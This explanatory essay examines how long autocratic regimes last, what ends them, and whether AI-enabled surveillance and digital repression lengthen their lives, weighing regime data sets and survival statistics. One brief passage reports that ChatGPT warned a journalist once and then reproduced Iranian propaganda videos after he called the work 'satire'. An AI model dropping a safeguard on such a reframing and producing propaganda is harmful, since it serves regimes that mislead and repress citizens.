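# How long regimes that govern and control with AI are likely to last

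## What a regime is, how regimes end, and what AI does for them

An autocracy is a regime whose citizens cannot remove their leaders through free and fair elections. Several autocracies, most notably China and Russia, now use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise faces in the street, filter what people read online, identify suspected opponents and run public services. Some writers argue that stronger AI could make such regimes very hard to end, perhaps for centuries. Sceptics reply that dictatorships with enormous secret police forces have collapsed within months, and that better surveillance does little to fix a failing economy or a corrupt ruling party.

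Political scientists have spent decades studying how long regimes last by counting them, dating their beginnings and ends, and looking for what shortened their lives. This section starts with their definitions because much depends on them.

### Regimes, leaders and states

A regime is the group that holds power in a country together with the rules it uses to pick leaders and make decisions. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, used a similar definition to identify 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They count informal rules as well as written ones, since many autocracies keep a constitution, a parliament and elections for show while a handful of people make the decisions. The group is small and excludes most members of a ruling party, who have no say in who leads or what policy is.

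The leader is the person at the top, such as a president, a king or a party secretary. The state is what the regime runs. *Regime, State, Violence, and Coercion*, from Post-Communist Regimes, follows Max Weber in defining the state as the institution through which a ruling elite holds the monopoly of legitimate violence and uses it to extract, manage and distribute resources within a territory. A textbook from W. W. Norton compares the state to a computer and the regime to its software. The comparison fits tax offices and police stations, which often keep operating under new rulers, but it leaves out that a regime is made up of people with their own interests to protect.

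A regime can outlast its leader, as Egypt's did. In 1981 Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat, hoping to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, another military officer and ruling-party official from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same group kept governing by the same basic rules. *all_gwf_periods*, a published list of the cases in the Geddes data, has a single Egyptian regime that began in 1952 and was still in power at the end of 2010. Gamal Abdel Nasser, Sadat and Mubarak all led it.

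A regime can also end while its leader stays in office. In 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed the congress and took over its powers, and the same list records the end of one regime and the start of another in that year.

Since the Second World War, only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies have brought a change of regime, so measuring durability by leaders' terms in office makes autocracies look more fragile than they are. Counting unbroken years of autocracy overstates their durability. In the Geddes coding, Iran has had no democratic interlude since 1925, yet two regimes have governed it, the monarchy of the Pahlavi shahs until 1979 and the clerical regime that overthrew it.

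Scholars disagree about when one regime ends and the next begins. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) uses nearly the same definition as Geddes and colleagues but counts smaller changes in the rules as the end of a regime. It splits the Iranian monarchy at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, after which the Shah ruled personally instead of sharing power with an elected prime minister. This turns one regime of 53 years into three of roughly 16, 12 and 25 years. For the countries and years that both teams cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. An average regime lifetime is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses.

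An elected government can also turn a country into an autocracy. Geddes and colleagues code a regime as autocratic if its leader took power other than through reasonably fair, competitive elections, if an elected government later restricted competition, for instance by arresting opposition politicians, or if the army bars popular parties from standing.

### Six ways for a regime to end

Geddes and colleagues record how each autocratic regime lost power, and their categories come down to six.

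- In a military coup, officers seize power, as they did in Egypt in 1952 when they removed the king. A coup that replaces one general with another from the same inner circle changes only the leader. If the new officers represent a different group, such as a rival ethnic group in a country where ethnicity organises politics, the regime has ended.
- Mass protest can drive the ruler out, as it drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979.
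- An incumbent can lose an election. The regime ends only if the winner takes office. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which had governed for most of the twentieth century, lost the presidency this way in 2000.
- Insiders can change the rules so that a different group may hold or choose the leadership. A military junta may turn itself into a one-party state, or a ruling party may open real competition.
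- Rebels can win a civil war. Laurent Kabila's forces took the capital of Zaire in 1997 and ended the rule of Mobutu Sese Seko.
- A foreign army can invade, as the United States and its allies did in Iraq in 2003.

The end of an autocracy need not bring democracy. More than half of the autocratic breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues identified led to another autocracy.

These categories describe the final event that brought a regime down, but they can obscure who was responsible. Zine Ben Ali, the dictator of Tunisia, fled in January 2011 after weeks of protest, and the officers and civilian officials who had supported him then cooperated in a move towards democracy. If they had united behind a successor, as Egypt's elite did in 1981, the protests might have removed Ben Ali but left the regime in place.

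### Whom a ruler must manage, and by what means

A ruler who wants to avoid all six endings has to keep three groups in line: the public, the elite of party bosses, ministers and business owners, and the security forces, meaning the police, army and secret services that carry out orders. Scholars divide these groups in slightly different ways. Svolik (2012) describes the dictator's conflicts with the masses and with the elites who share power. Johannes Gerschewski separates ordinary citizens from organised opponents and treats military commanders as part of the elite. The security forces are worth treating separately in a discussion of AI because people ordered to arrest or shoot can refuse, and some writers expect machines to replace those people.

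In *The three pillars of stability* (2013), Gerschewski argues that every lasting autocracy rests on legitimation, repression and co-optation. In his later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, he matches each to a threat. Rulers legitimise themselves to control the masses, repress the opposition to stop it organising, and co-opt potential rivals within the elite.

Legitimation is the process of gaining support. Gerschewski, following Weber, uses the term descriptively, asking only whether people believe in the regime's right to rule, or at least put up with it. He divides support into two kinds. Specific support is given in return for benefits such as growth, order or social security. Diffuse support attaches to what the regime stands for, such as an ideology, a religion, the nation or a charismatic leader. On his account, China's Communist Party rebuilt its standing after the Tiananmen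 protests of 1989 with a mixture of economic performance, nationalism and ideology. Diffuse support is very hard to measure, since people in an autocracy have reason to lie to pollsters. A lack of protest is little evidence of support, because repression also prevents protest.

Repression is the use or threat of physical sanctions to punish people and deter others. Gerschewski borrows a distinction between high-intensity repression, which is visible and targets opposition leaders, large organisations or mass demonstrations, and low-intensity repression, which includes surveillance, harassment and the denial of jobs or university places. He thinks repression is too expensive to sustain a regime alone in the long run.

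Co-optation means giving benefits to people who could damage the ruling group so that they support it instead. These benefits include seats in parliament, party posts, contracts, patronage and tolerated corruption. Burma's military rulers gave each senior officer a domain rich enough to keep him loyal but too limited to make him dangerous. They also gathered incriminating evidence on officers in case they needed to discipline one.

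The three means support one another. A rival who has been given a ministry is less likely to lead a protest, and police pressure makes it riskier for anyone else to try. All three usually need a steady supply of money and power from outside, and Gerschewski compares the ruler to a plate spinner whose plates fall when he stops. He suggests that some repression can sustain itself for a time, as in North Korea in the late 1950s, when each addition to the network of camps and security offices made the rest more useful.

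Gerschewski's scheme has held up well as a description of what rulers do, but less well as an explanation of why regimes survive. Gerschewski himself called the evidence on legitimation anecdotal. Lueders and Croissant tested the model in 2014 and found that it explained little about competitive autocracies, which hold contested elections. *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies* takes up the debate that followed.

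### What states use AI for today

Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, connect these means to digital technology through a dictator's three aims: to know what his subjects and his elite are doing and planning, to influence their behaviour, and to influence their beliefs. Repression and co-optation act on behaviour, legitimation acts on beliefs, and both kinds of influence require knowledge first. AI helps most obviously with gathering that knowledge. Secret police used to need people to watch, listen and file, but software now does much of that work at a fraction of the cost.

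Surveillance and identification is the best-documented use. Moscow's authorities have collected comprehensive data on residents since 2014, according to the journalist Andrei Zakharov (summarised in Global Voices, *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance*, 2026). By 2023 more than 220,000 video devices fed a single storage and processing centre. In 2021 police arrested Yevgeny Yesenov at his flat the day after a rally, in the first case in which Russian authorities jailed people based on video analysis. The city presented Sfera, its face-recognition system for paying metro fares, as a convenience for passengers. But *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests.

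Regimes can use AI to shape beliefs through censorship and propaganda. Programs scan social media for critical posts and report the accounts behind them. Chinese developers build party censorship into their language models, which will not answer questions about the Tiananmen protests. Many of these models are released for anyone to modify, so versions made by developers abroad may have the same gaps. A regime can also make propaganda with foreign AI. A France 24 journalist used the American chatbot ChatGPT to reproduce Iranian propaganda videos featuring Lego figures. It warned him once, but continued after he called the work satire.

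Police who try to predict unrest target people who have not yet done anything. In Xinjiang, in western China, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines biometric, medical, electricity, location and phone data on the mostly Muslim Uyghur population, and even records of second-hand car sales. Officials can also enter religious acts, such as donating to a mosque. Collecting all this takes advanced computer vision, yet Sania and colleagues report that people are selected for detention by simple fixed rules, not machine-learned forecasts. The platform has demonstrably helped police detain people on a mass scale, but the detentions are not evidence that it can identify future rebels. Moscow police have used a cruder method, arresting past protesters shortly before major holidays.

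Administration is the use of AI that affects the most people. Software can process permits, payments and benefit claims, and a government that does this well earns specific support, meaning approval of its performance. The government also acquires a file on each citizen. Schlumberger and colleagues note that digital public services let a government record every bureaucratic step a person takes. They add that Chinese provinces with social credit systems, which rate people on their conduct, use such records in the ratings.

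Democracies use many of the same tools. Sania and colleagues compared six systems in six countries, including licence-plate cameras in the United States and facial recognition vans in Britain, and found features that enable repression in both democracies and autocracies. They chose systems with enough public documentation in English, so their sample cannot show which kind of regime abuses AI more. One case suggests that regimes may differ in whether they abandon faulty systems. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often, and abandoned it after a series of audits, while Sfera and the Xinjiang platform are still expanding.

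### People still carry out the orders

In all the Russian and Chinese cases above, people still do some of the work. Cameras found Yesenov, and police officers went to his door. No state is fully automated, with machines doing the work of police, army and offices and no staff who could refuse, so arguments about how long one would last can't be checked against a real case.

Human involvement can still become minimal. The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. The military says that analysts check each target against international law. Investigative reports describe analysts who spent about 20 seconds on a target, confirming only that he was male.

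Evidence on systems already in use is limited because states have used AI heavily for little more than a decade. China's present regime dates from 1949 and has had such tools for perhaps a sixth of its existence. The large data sets on regime lifetimes end in 2010 (Geddes and colleagues) and 2016 (Djuve and colleagues), so nearly every lifetime they record belongs to a regime that governed without AI. No one has yet observed a regime that used AI from its founding to its fall. For regimes still standing, their current age is only a minimum for how long they will last. Researchers are left to compare the risk of collapse from one year to the next, or to look closely at what happened when a regime with these tools ran into serious trouble.

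## How long regimes have lasted and what shortened their lives

The main record of how long autocracies last is the Autocratic Regimes Data Set, which lists 280 of them between 1946 and 2010. Geddes, Wright and Frantz explain in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that they classified every independent country with more than a million inhabitants in 2009, year by year, as an autocracy, a democracy or neither. A country was neither if, for example, foreign troops occupied it or it had no central government. The data set gives each regime's exact start and end dates and roughly how many people died when it fell.

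The median lifetime of the regimes in the list is 14 years, meaning half had fallen by that age. The average leader lasted about seven years. Unbroken stretches of undemocratic rule have a median length of 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy. One stretch can include several regimes. In Bolivia, current and former officers ruled from 1964 to 1979, and Geddes and colleagues divide those 15 years into three regimes.

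*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) uses a version of the dataset that runs to 2017. That version still leaves out very small countries, such as Brunei, and countries where the state has lost most of its territory in a civil war, such as Libya after 2011.

### Lifetimes by type of regime

Geddes and colleagues sort autocracies by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. A ruling party controls them in a dominant-party regime, a royal family in a monarchy, and a group of officers who can restrain one another in a military regime. In a personalist regime, one man and his circle control them. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but his regime counts as personalist because he shut most of the army out of decision-making.

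About 2 per cent of monarchies fell each year, compared with about 13 per cent of military regimes. Military and personalist regimes had a median lifetime of eight years. The figure for monarchies is based on few cases, because autocratic monarchies have ended in only eight countries since 1945.

Geddes had published lifetimes by type fifteen years earlier in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), which covered 163 regimes that had lasted at least three years and left out monarchies. She used "single-party" for what the later list calls dominant-party regimes.

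| Type | Average life of regimes that had ended (years) | Average age of regimes still in power in 1998 (years) | Share still in power in 1998 | Average share falling in a five-year period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 | 7.3 | 11% | 35% |
| Personalist | 15.1 | 18.8 | 16% | 20% |
| Single-party | 22.7 | 35.1 | 50% | 8% |

The first column of figures covers only regimes that had already ended. Half of the single-party regimes were still in power in 1998 and had lasted 35 years on average, so 22.7 years underestimates how long such regimes last.

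Geddes explains the differences by what insiders stand to lose. Most officers care more about the unity of the army than about governing. If quarrels over policy threaten to split it, they would rather return to the barracks, where they usually keep their careers and often get a larger budget from a nervous new government. She illustrates this with a game between a majority of officers who prefer to stay in the barracks and a minority who prefer to seize power. The minority scores 5 if the whole army intervenes, 4 if the whole army stays out, and minus 20 if it tries alone and fails. She chose these numbers to show the order of preferences and did not measure them. The large penalty for failing alone illustrates why officers tend to enter and leave government together.

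Unlike military officers, members of a ruling party cannot return to the barracks if they give up power. Rival factions quarrel over policy and leadership, but each does better inside a governing party than outside one, so they rarely push a quarrel far enough to bring the party down. A personalist ruler's followers also have strong reasons to stay loyal, because losing his favour can mean poverty, exile or prison. But personalist regimes are more fragile than party regimes, since they reward fewer people and seldom outlive their founder for long.

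Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing office, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Leaders who expect this have good reason not to negotiate. Coups, uprisings, invasions or other uses of force ended more than 80 per cent of personalist regimes.

The link between type and lifetime is probably weaker than the table implies. Some regimes change type, typically when an officer who took power with his colleagues pushes them aside, and Geddes classified such cases by their later and usually more stable period. A junta that fell after four years therefore counts as military, while one whose leader survived long enough to make himself supreme counts as personalist. Some of the short life of military regimes comes from this sorting. Her rule for ruling parties makes single-party regimes look longer-lived.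 She counted a party regime as ended only when the party had handed over power, so Botswana, which many Africa specialists regard as a democracy, appears as a surviving autocracy. Under a looser rule, the share of single-party regimes still in power in 1998 drops from 50 to 33 per cent.

### From coups to protests

Autocracies now fall less often to coups and more often to protests than they did during the Cold War. Frantz and colleagues report that of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third fell to coups and 16 per cent to protests. Of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, about 9 per cent fell to coups and 23 per cent to protests. Elections ended about as many regimes as protests did in the later period, and several of those elections, such as Egypt's in 2012, took place during or after mass protests. Frantz and colleagues conclude that protest is now the main threat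 to autocratic rulers.

Protest's share of regime falls rose, but the rate at which it brought regimes down barely changed. In the earlier period it brought down 16 per cent of the 198 regimes that fell, or about 32 in 55 years. Between 2001 and 2017 it brought down 23 per cent of only about forty, or nine or ten in 17 years. Both rates are a little more than one every two years. Successful coups fell from more than one a year to about one every four years, and protest gained its larger share mostly because coups became rare.

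But protests became more common. From 2000 to 2017, 60 per cent of dictatorships faced at least one protest of 50 or more people. If more protests bring down about as many regimes as before, the average protest has become less dangerous to a ruler. Frantz and colleagues suggest one reason is that social media lets people gather without the organisation that a lasting movement needs.

Regimes have also grown older. The typical dictatorship governed for about a decade between 1946 and 2000, and for almost 25 years after that. Part of the increase came from the disappearance of coups and the decline of military regimes, which became much less common from the 1980s on. Another part came from when regimes were founded. Many African and Asian countries became independent between the late 1940s and the 1970s, and a regime founded at independence in 1960 could not have been 25 years old in 1970.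 The increase is therefore poor evidence that a regime founded today will last two and a half times as long as one founded in 1950.

### From annual risk to lifetime

For questions about the future, a more useful measure is the annual collapse risk, the probability that a regime standing at the start of a year has fallen by its end. Statisticians call this the hazard. Leaving out foreign invasions, Frantz and colleagues counted 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017 and put the baseline risk at 3.7 per cent a year.

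Suppose that the risk is the same every year. A regime then has a 96.3 per cent chance of surviving any one year. Its chance of surviving two is 0.963 × 0.963, or 92.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving *n* years is 0.963 multiplied by itself *n* times. The median lifetime is the value of *n* at which that chance has dropped to one half:

0.963ⁿ = 0.5, so *n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.963 ≈ 18.4 years.

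At an annual risk of 3.7 per cent, about 69 of 100 regimes starting together would be left after ten years, 39 after 25, 15 after 50 and two after a century. The average lifetime, about 27 years, is longer than the median because a few regimes last very long. Dividing 69 by the annual percentage risk gives a quick estimate of the median in years. Monarchies, which lose 2 per cent of their number a year, have a median of about 34 years. Halving the 3.7 per cent risk would double the median to about 37 years.

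The same method corrects the underestimate for party regimes. Geddes found that 8 per cent of them fell in an average five-year period, which is about 1.7 per cent a year. If that rate held, half would still be in power after about 42 years, nearly twice the average lifetime of those that had already ended.

The 3.7 per cent figure is uncertain because it rests on only 41 collapses. Even if each collapse were independent of the others, a true risk anywhere from roughly 2.7 to 5 per cent could have produced this count by chance, which would put the median between about 25 and 14 years. Collapses also come in clusters. In 2011 protests spread from Tunisia to Egypt, Libya and Yemen, and all four countries lost rulers who had held power for decades. The share of single-party regimes that fell rose from 4 per cent in 1985–1989 to 26 per cent in 1990–1994, when the Soviet bloc broke up. The 3.7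 per cent averages over calm periods and bad ones, and the next decade could be either.

Forecasters can still use the 3.7 per cent annual rate for rough expectations about a large group. Fortune (2026) reports that there are now 92 autocracies, citing the 2026 report of the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates democracies. At that rate, three or four of them would fall in a typical year. This estimate is approximate because V-Dem defines autocracy differently from Geddes and colleagues.

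Assuming the same constant risk for every regime is also a simplification, because regimes differ. Suppose there are 100 new regimes, of which 50 are frail, with a 10 per cent risk of falling each year, and 50 are sturdy, with a 2 per cent risk. In the first year the group's average risk is 6 per cent. After 20 years only about six of the frail regimes are left, along with 33 of the sturdy ones, and the average risk among the survivors is 3.2 per cent. The average fell because most of the frail regimes had fallen, although no single regime had become safer.

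A falling average risk of collapse does not show that individual regimes grow stronger with age, because the average can also fall as frail regimes collapse and drop out. Some regimes may grow stronger, as rulers place loyal people in the army and opponents give up or leave. The Chinese regime has survived since 1949, so it was probably never among the frail ones, but its survival does not show that age protects it. Frantz and colleagues allow for regime age in their statistical models when they test whether digital repression lowers the risk of collapse.

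### Empires and premodern states

The postwar list includes too few very old regimes to show what happens to them. Hardly any were more than a century old, and Oman's monarchy, which the list dates from 1741, is an extreme exception. To find out whether political orders wear out over centuries, researchers have studied ancient and medieval ones instead.

In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Samuel Arbesman (2011) measured how long empires lasted, using data that span more than three thousand years. The lifetimes followed the pattern that a constant risk of collapse would produce, so an old empire was as likely to collapse in any given year as a young one.

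Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and his colleagues reached a different answer in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age, on 324 premodern states spanning five millennia (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*). The risk that a state would end rose during its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to persist for millennia. The rise was much more gradual than in people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, argues that droughts and other disasters were often only triggers, and that whether a state survived them depended on its internal condition.

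The two results are hard to reconcile, but the example of frail and sturdy regimes helps. In a mixed group, the early loss of the frail members lowers the average risk over time. If ageing also raises each member's risk, the two effects can cancel out, and the group's risk will look constant. Arbesman's finding is therefore compatible with some ageing. A rise such as the one Scheffer and colleagues found has to be strong enough to outweigh the effect of early losses. That rise may be overstated, though, because a state that lasted 20 years and left few buildings or texts is less likely to appear in a historical data set than one that lasted 300. If many short-lived states are missing, the early risk will look too low and the later rise too steep.

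Pooling these figures with the postwar ones would be a mistake, because Scheffer and colleagues measured states, while Geddes and colleagues measured the groups that ran them. Combining the 324 states with the 280 regimes would produce a longer average lifetime only because states outlast their rulers. The causes of collapse also differ, since conquest commonly ended premodern states but foreign invasion has rarely ended an autocracy since 1945. A 200-year period of rising risk therefore cannot be used to forecast how long a ruling party founded in the twentieth century will last.

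In its account of the study, the University of Exeter also points out that today's societies differ in many ways from those in the sample. Scheffer thinks the comparison is still useful because perceived unfairness and scarcity caused discontent then and may do so now.

### Economic crisis

Of the conditions that political scientists blame for regime collapse, a failing economy has the best statistical support. But *Democracy and Development*, by Adam Przeworski and his co-authors, concludes that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues object that the book counts only unbroken stretches of undemocratic rule, which end when a country becomes democratic. If a recession brings down one dictatorship and another replaces it, the collapse is missing from the data, although most autocratic breakdowns lead to another dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues therefore think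 the book shows only that crises do not make democracy more likely.

An earlier article by Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, from 1997, did find that low growth made a change of regime more likely. They tried several measures of economic performance, including averages over longer periods, but only growth in the previous year made a difference.

Geddes compared types of regime by their economic growth in the year before they fell. In military regimes that fell before 1993, income per person had grown by an average of 0.4 per cent that year, which is weak but not a crisis. It had shrunk by 0.5 per cent in personalist regimes and by about 4 per cent in single-party regimes. Ruling parties tended to fall only after a severe contraction. This fits her account of what insiders want, since military officers, unlike party officials, have somewhere to go when things turn bad.

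The oil and debt crises that began at the end of the 1970s were a rough test of which regimes survive economic shocks. All 14 military regimes in power just before the second oil shock had fallen by 1988. Of the single-party regimes that did not depend on a foreign army, 85 per cent were still in power a decade after the shock, and 59 per cent in 1998. Cuba's regime was still in power in 2017, although by one estimate incomes there fell by half after Soviet subsidies stopped. Geddes thinks the crisis helped end the military regimes by widening existing splits among officers and bringing more people out to protest.

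These growth figures cover only regimes that fell. They leave out regimes that survived a 4 per cent contraction, so we cannot use them to work out how much a recession adds to the annual risk of collapse. A weakening regime can also damage its own economy, as investors leave and strikes spread. Geddes therefore used growth in the year before the fall instead of the year of the fall, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

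### Corruption

Statistical evidence suggests that corruption often lengthens a regime's life, even though it wastes money and angers the public. In *Political Corruption and Institutional Stability*, Hanne Fjelde and Håvard Hegre (2014) compared countries between 1985 and 2008 and found that corrupt autocracies, and corrupt regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features, were more stable than less corrupt regimes of the same sort. They argue that rulers use corrupt payments and favours to build networks of clients, which give them influence beyond their official powers.

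Studies of personalist rule describe the same mechanism. Geddes draws on Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle's work on Africa, which describes insiders who live off state or party posts, have no following of their own, and are compromised by the regime's corruption. They would lose their income and might face prosecution if they defected, so corruption can make them more loyal even though it makes the regime unpopular.

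This arrangement needs a steady flow of money. Most African economies had been in trouble for at least ten years before their personalist regimes began to fall in large numbers. Worldwide, 18 per cent of personalist regimes fell in 1985–1989 and 42 per cent in 1990–1994. Geddes argues that the poor economy was not enough by itself, and that supporters deserted after foreign lenders and donors demanded cuts in the public jobs, subsidies and state contracts with which rulers had paid them. The sample is small, at 22 and 19 regimes in the two periods, and the end of the Cold War removed foreign backing from some of the same rulers at the same time.

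There is good reason to doubt that corruption stabilizes regimes as much as the correlation suggests. A regime that has lasted for decades has had more time to build corrupt networks, so durability may also cause corruption. Fjelde and Hegre studied whether a country's formal institutions changed, but a ruling group can lose power without such a change. Most international measures of corruption record what experts and business people believe about a country, so secretive regimes may look less corrupt than they are. Still, the evidence does not show that corruption steadily weakens a regime until it falls. Corruption seems to do the most harm when a regime runs out of money.

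### Legitimacy

Many histories of collapse list lost legitimacy as a cause, but it is the hardest of the three factors to test. One reason is that people hide their real political opinions in public, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. This misleads rulers as well as pollsters. Frantz and colleagues describe it as a long-standing weakness of dictatorships, because people tell a government less as it represses them more.

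If the only evidence that a regime lost legitimacy is that it collapsed, then explaining the collapse by lost legitimacy is circular. Survival is not clear evidence of legitimacy either. Cuba's regime survived a terrible decade, which could reflect either loyalty or fear. Acceptance that depends on growth, often called performance legitimacy, is also hard to isolate because it falls when the economy does. If a regime collapses after a recession, it is hard to separate the effect of lost approval from that of losing the money that had paid the police and the party.

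Elections offer a partial way round this. Many autocracies hold elections in which opposition parties can win seats, although the ruling party has most of the money, television time and officials on its side. *Electoral Volatility and Regime Survival in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* (Kim, Bernhard and Hicken, 2022) uses election results from 111 such regimes in 79 countries between 1945 and 2018. It starts from the standard index of electoral volatility, which adds up the size of every party's gain or loss in seat share between two elections and halves the total. If the ruling party falls from 70 to 55 per cent of seats, one opposition party rises from 20 to 40 and another falls from 10 to 5, the index is (15 + 20 + 5) ÷ 2 = 20.

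But the index is also 20 if the ruling party keeps 60 per cent and two opposition parties swap shares of 30 and 10, which may not threaten the ruler. Kim and colleagues therefore separated the ruling party's losses from movements within the opposition. They divided those movements into seats that changed hands because parties appeared or vanished and seats that moved between existing opposition parties. Democratisation became more likely when the ruling party lost seats and seats also moved between existing opposition parties. Researchers expect the reverse in a democracy, where the arrival of new parties is the warning sign.

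One explanation is that a ruling party stays safe by co-opting opposition politicians, who then don't seriously challenge it. When voters abandon the ruling party and also shift their support among opposition parties, that arrangement is breaking down. A heavy loss of seats also weakens the ruler's claim to a popular mandate.

Election results measure support more directly than a regime's collapse does, but still only indirectly. Voters may desert a ruling party because prices have risen or a minister has left to found his own movement, and rulers can bribe voters or falsify the count. Kim and colleagues leave out regimes whose results have little to do with how people voted. Their method cannot cover China, which has no direct national elections, or Vietnam, where only the ruling party may compete.

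## Do regimes with more digital repression last longer?

Digital repression is the use of the internet, social media and AI to monitor, censor or punish citizens. If it protects regimes, those that use more of it should be less likely to collapse in any given year than otherwise similar regimes that use less. In 2020, Frantz and colleagues tested this on the autocracies in power between 2001 and 2017.

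### Scoring digital repression

Their scores come from the Digital Society Project, which asks experts on each country, usually five or more, about politics online. Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Society Survey Codebook*, list the questions and the answers that experts can choose from. Frantz and colleagues used six of them:

- how much political content the government deletes or filters on social media
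- how comprehensively it monitors political content there
- how often it shuts down social media platforms
- how often it shuts down the internet
- how often it blocks websites to censor political information
- how many people use social media platforms that the state controls

They combined the six ratings into an index that averages −0.51 for democracies and 0.79 for dictatorships. A one-unit rise is a large change, a little more than one standard deviation among dictatorships. They also built an index of digital capacity, which measures what a government could do if it chose to, such as blocking any website.

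The six ratings agree closely with one another but poorly with other evidence. Two counts of internet shutdowns correlate with the index at only 0.20 and 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Frantz and colleagues think this is because the counts include local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while the experts rate each country as a whole.

China ranks only eighth among the dictatorships, behind South Sudan and the Tunisian regime that fell in 2011, which ranks third. The index measures how much a government interferes online, and crude methods can achieve a lot of that. Eritrea and Tajikistan score higher than their technical capacity would suggest, probably because switching off the internet takes little skill.

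### Less protest, more violence

Tunisia also shows why the timing of the scores matters. Its score dropped sharply in 2011, after protesters drove out Ben Ali. Comparing the 2011 score with the events of 2011 would make low repression look like a cause of the uprising. Frantz and colleagues therefore compared each year's events with the previous year's score.

In any given year, 58 per cent of the regimes faced at least one anti-government protest. A one-unit rise in digital repression lowered that probability by 4 to 6 percentage points. Using a measure based on the number of protests, they found a reduction of 6 to 10 per cent. (The study's main text says that 60 per cent of dictatorships faced a protest at some time in the period. Its appendix gives 94 per cent, which suggests that the lower figure is really the yearly rate.)

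Every method in the appendix gave a negative estimate, though some of the estimates were not statistically significant. The size of the reduction is much less certain. One standard method, which compares each regime with itself over time, put it at about 35 points.

Cambodia is their main example. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands of people demanded a new vote. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, set up a "Cyber War Team" to flag hostile posts, and passed a law that gave it more control over telecoms firms. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used force against the protesters, so it is unclear from this case how much of the decline the digital measures caused.

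Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings tended to rise in years when a regime's digital repression rose. Increases in digital repression also tended to come before increases in violence, and the researchers found no sign that violence rose first. Digital repression could in principle replace violence by stopping protests early, but the two probably rise together because surveillance shows the police whom to arrest. In Egypt, the authorities put software on dissidents' phones that could read their messages and track their movements, and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

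These two findings have opposite implications for regime survival. Fewer protests should make a regime safer, but Frantz and colleagues note that violence often backfires and raises the risk of collapse.

### The effect on collapse

To measure the overall effect, the study treats each regime in each year as one observation and records whether it collapsed. Its survival model adjusts for the regime's age, its digital capacity, income per person, how many people use online news, whether a senior officer leads the regime, and whether it rests on a party that existed before it took power. Because of missing data, the models include only 35 of the 41 collapses reported in the study's main text, across 929 observations.

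They first compared regimes with one another. Regimes that scored one unit higher on digital repression had a collapse risk about 1.3 percentage points lower, from a base of 3.7 per cent a year. Some other differences in the same model were larger. Regimes with a supporting party had a risk about 3.5 points lower than those without, and regimes with one extra unit of digital capacity had a risk 2 points lower.

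If the 1.3 points were the effect of digital repression, it would matter a great deal over a regime's lifetime. The annual risk would fall from 3.7 to 2.4 per cent, and the median lifetime would rise from about 18 years to about 29:

ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.976 ≈ 28.5 years.

Of 100 regimes starting together, 30 would still be in power after 50 years, instead of 15. This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that allows for a median time in power anywhere from about 19 years to more than 50.

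Frantz and colleagues then asked whether a regime became safer when it increased its own digital repression. They estimated an effect of 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An effect of that size would add about two years to the median lifetime.

The second comparison is a better test of cause and effect. Regimes with high scores may have other advantages that help them survive, such as a disciplined party, a loyal army or plenty of money. A strong regime can afford more censors and better equipment, and would probably have lasted anyway. Comparing a regime with itself removes the effect of any advantage that stays the same over time, and most of the apparent benefit of digital repression disappeared in that comparison.

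The near-zero result is weak evidence that digital repression does nothing. Most regimes' scores hardly changed in 17 years, and less than a fifth of the variation in the index comes from changes within regimes. A government may also increase repression because it is in danger, as Cambodia's did, which would hide some of the protection that repression gives.

The difference between regimes is shaky too. It comes from a flexible machine-learning method, but two more conventional methods, probit and linear regression, did not find a significant effect. A table in the appendix marks the main result as significant, while the text beside it says it is not. According to the appendix, the results offer "little support" for the idea that digital repression stabilises autocracies.

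The sample would have to be about three and a half times as large for the probit estimate to become significant. At 35 collapses in 17 years, that means almost 60 years of data. Frantz and colleagues suggest that doubling the sample would be enough, but they assume that this would halve the margin of error. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so doubling the sample would reduce it by only about 30 per cent.

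### The claim in Foreign Affairs

In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, published in Foreign Affairs in early 2020, the same three researchers made a much stronger claim, that digital autocracies had grown "far more durable than their pre-tech predecessors". According to Democracy Digest, they pointed out that the typical dictatorship has ruled longer since 2000. This trend is weak evidence for the effect of technology, because it partly reflects the decline of coups and the ageing of regimes founded at independence.

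Better evidence is that regimes that survived from 2000 to 2017 had used more digital repression on average than those that fell. But this compares different regimes, and the link shrank to almost nothing when the researchers compared each regime with itself over time.

The article also argued that people who assume the state is watching will change their behaviour without physical repression, according to the extract published by CNAS (2020), the research institute where Kendall-Taylor works. That may be true of many citizens, but the study found that torture and killings increased with digital repression, so digital repression has not replaced physical violence.

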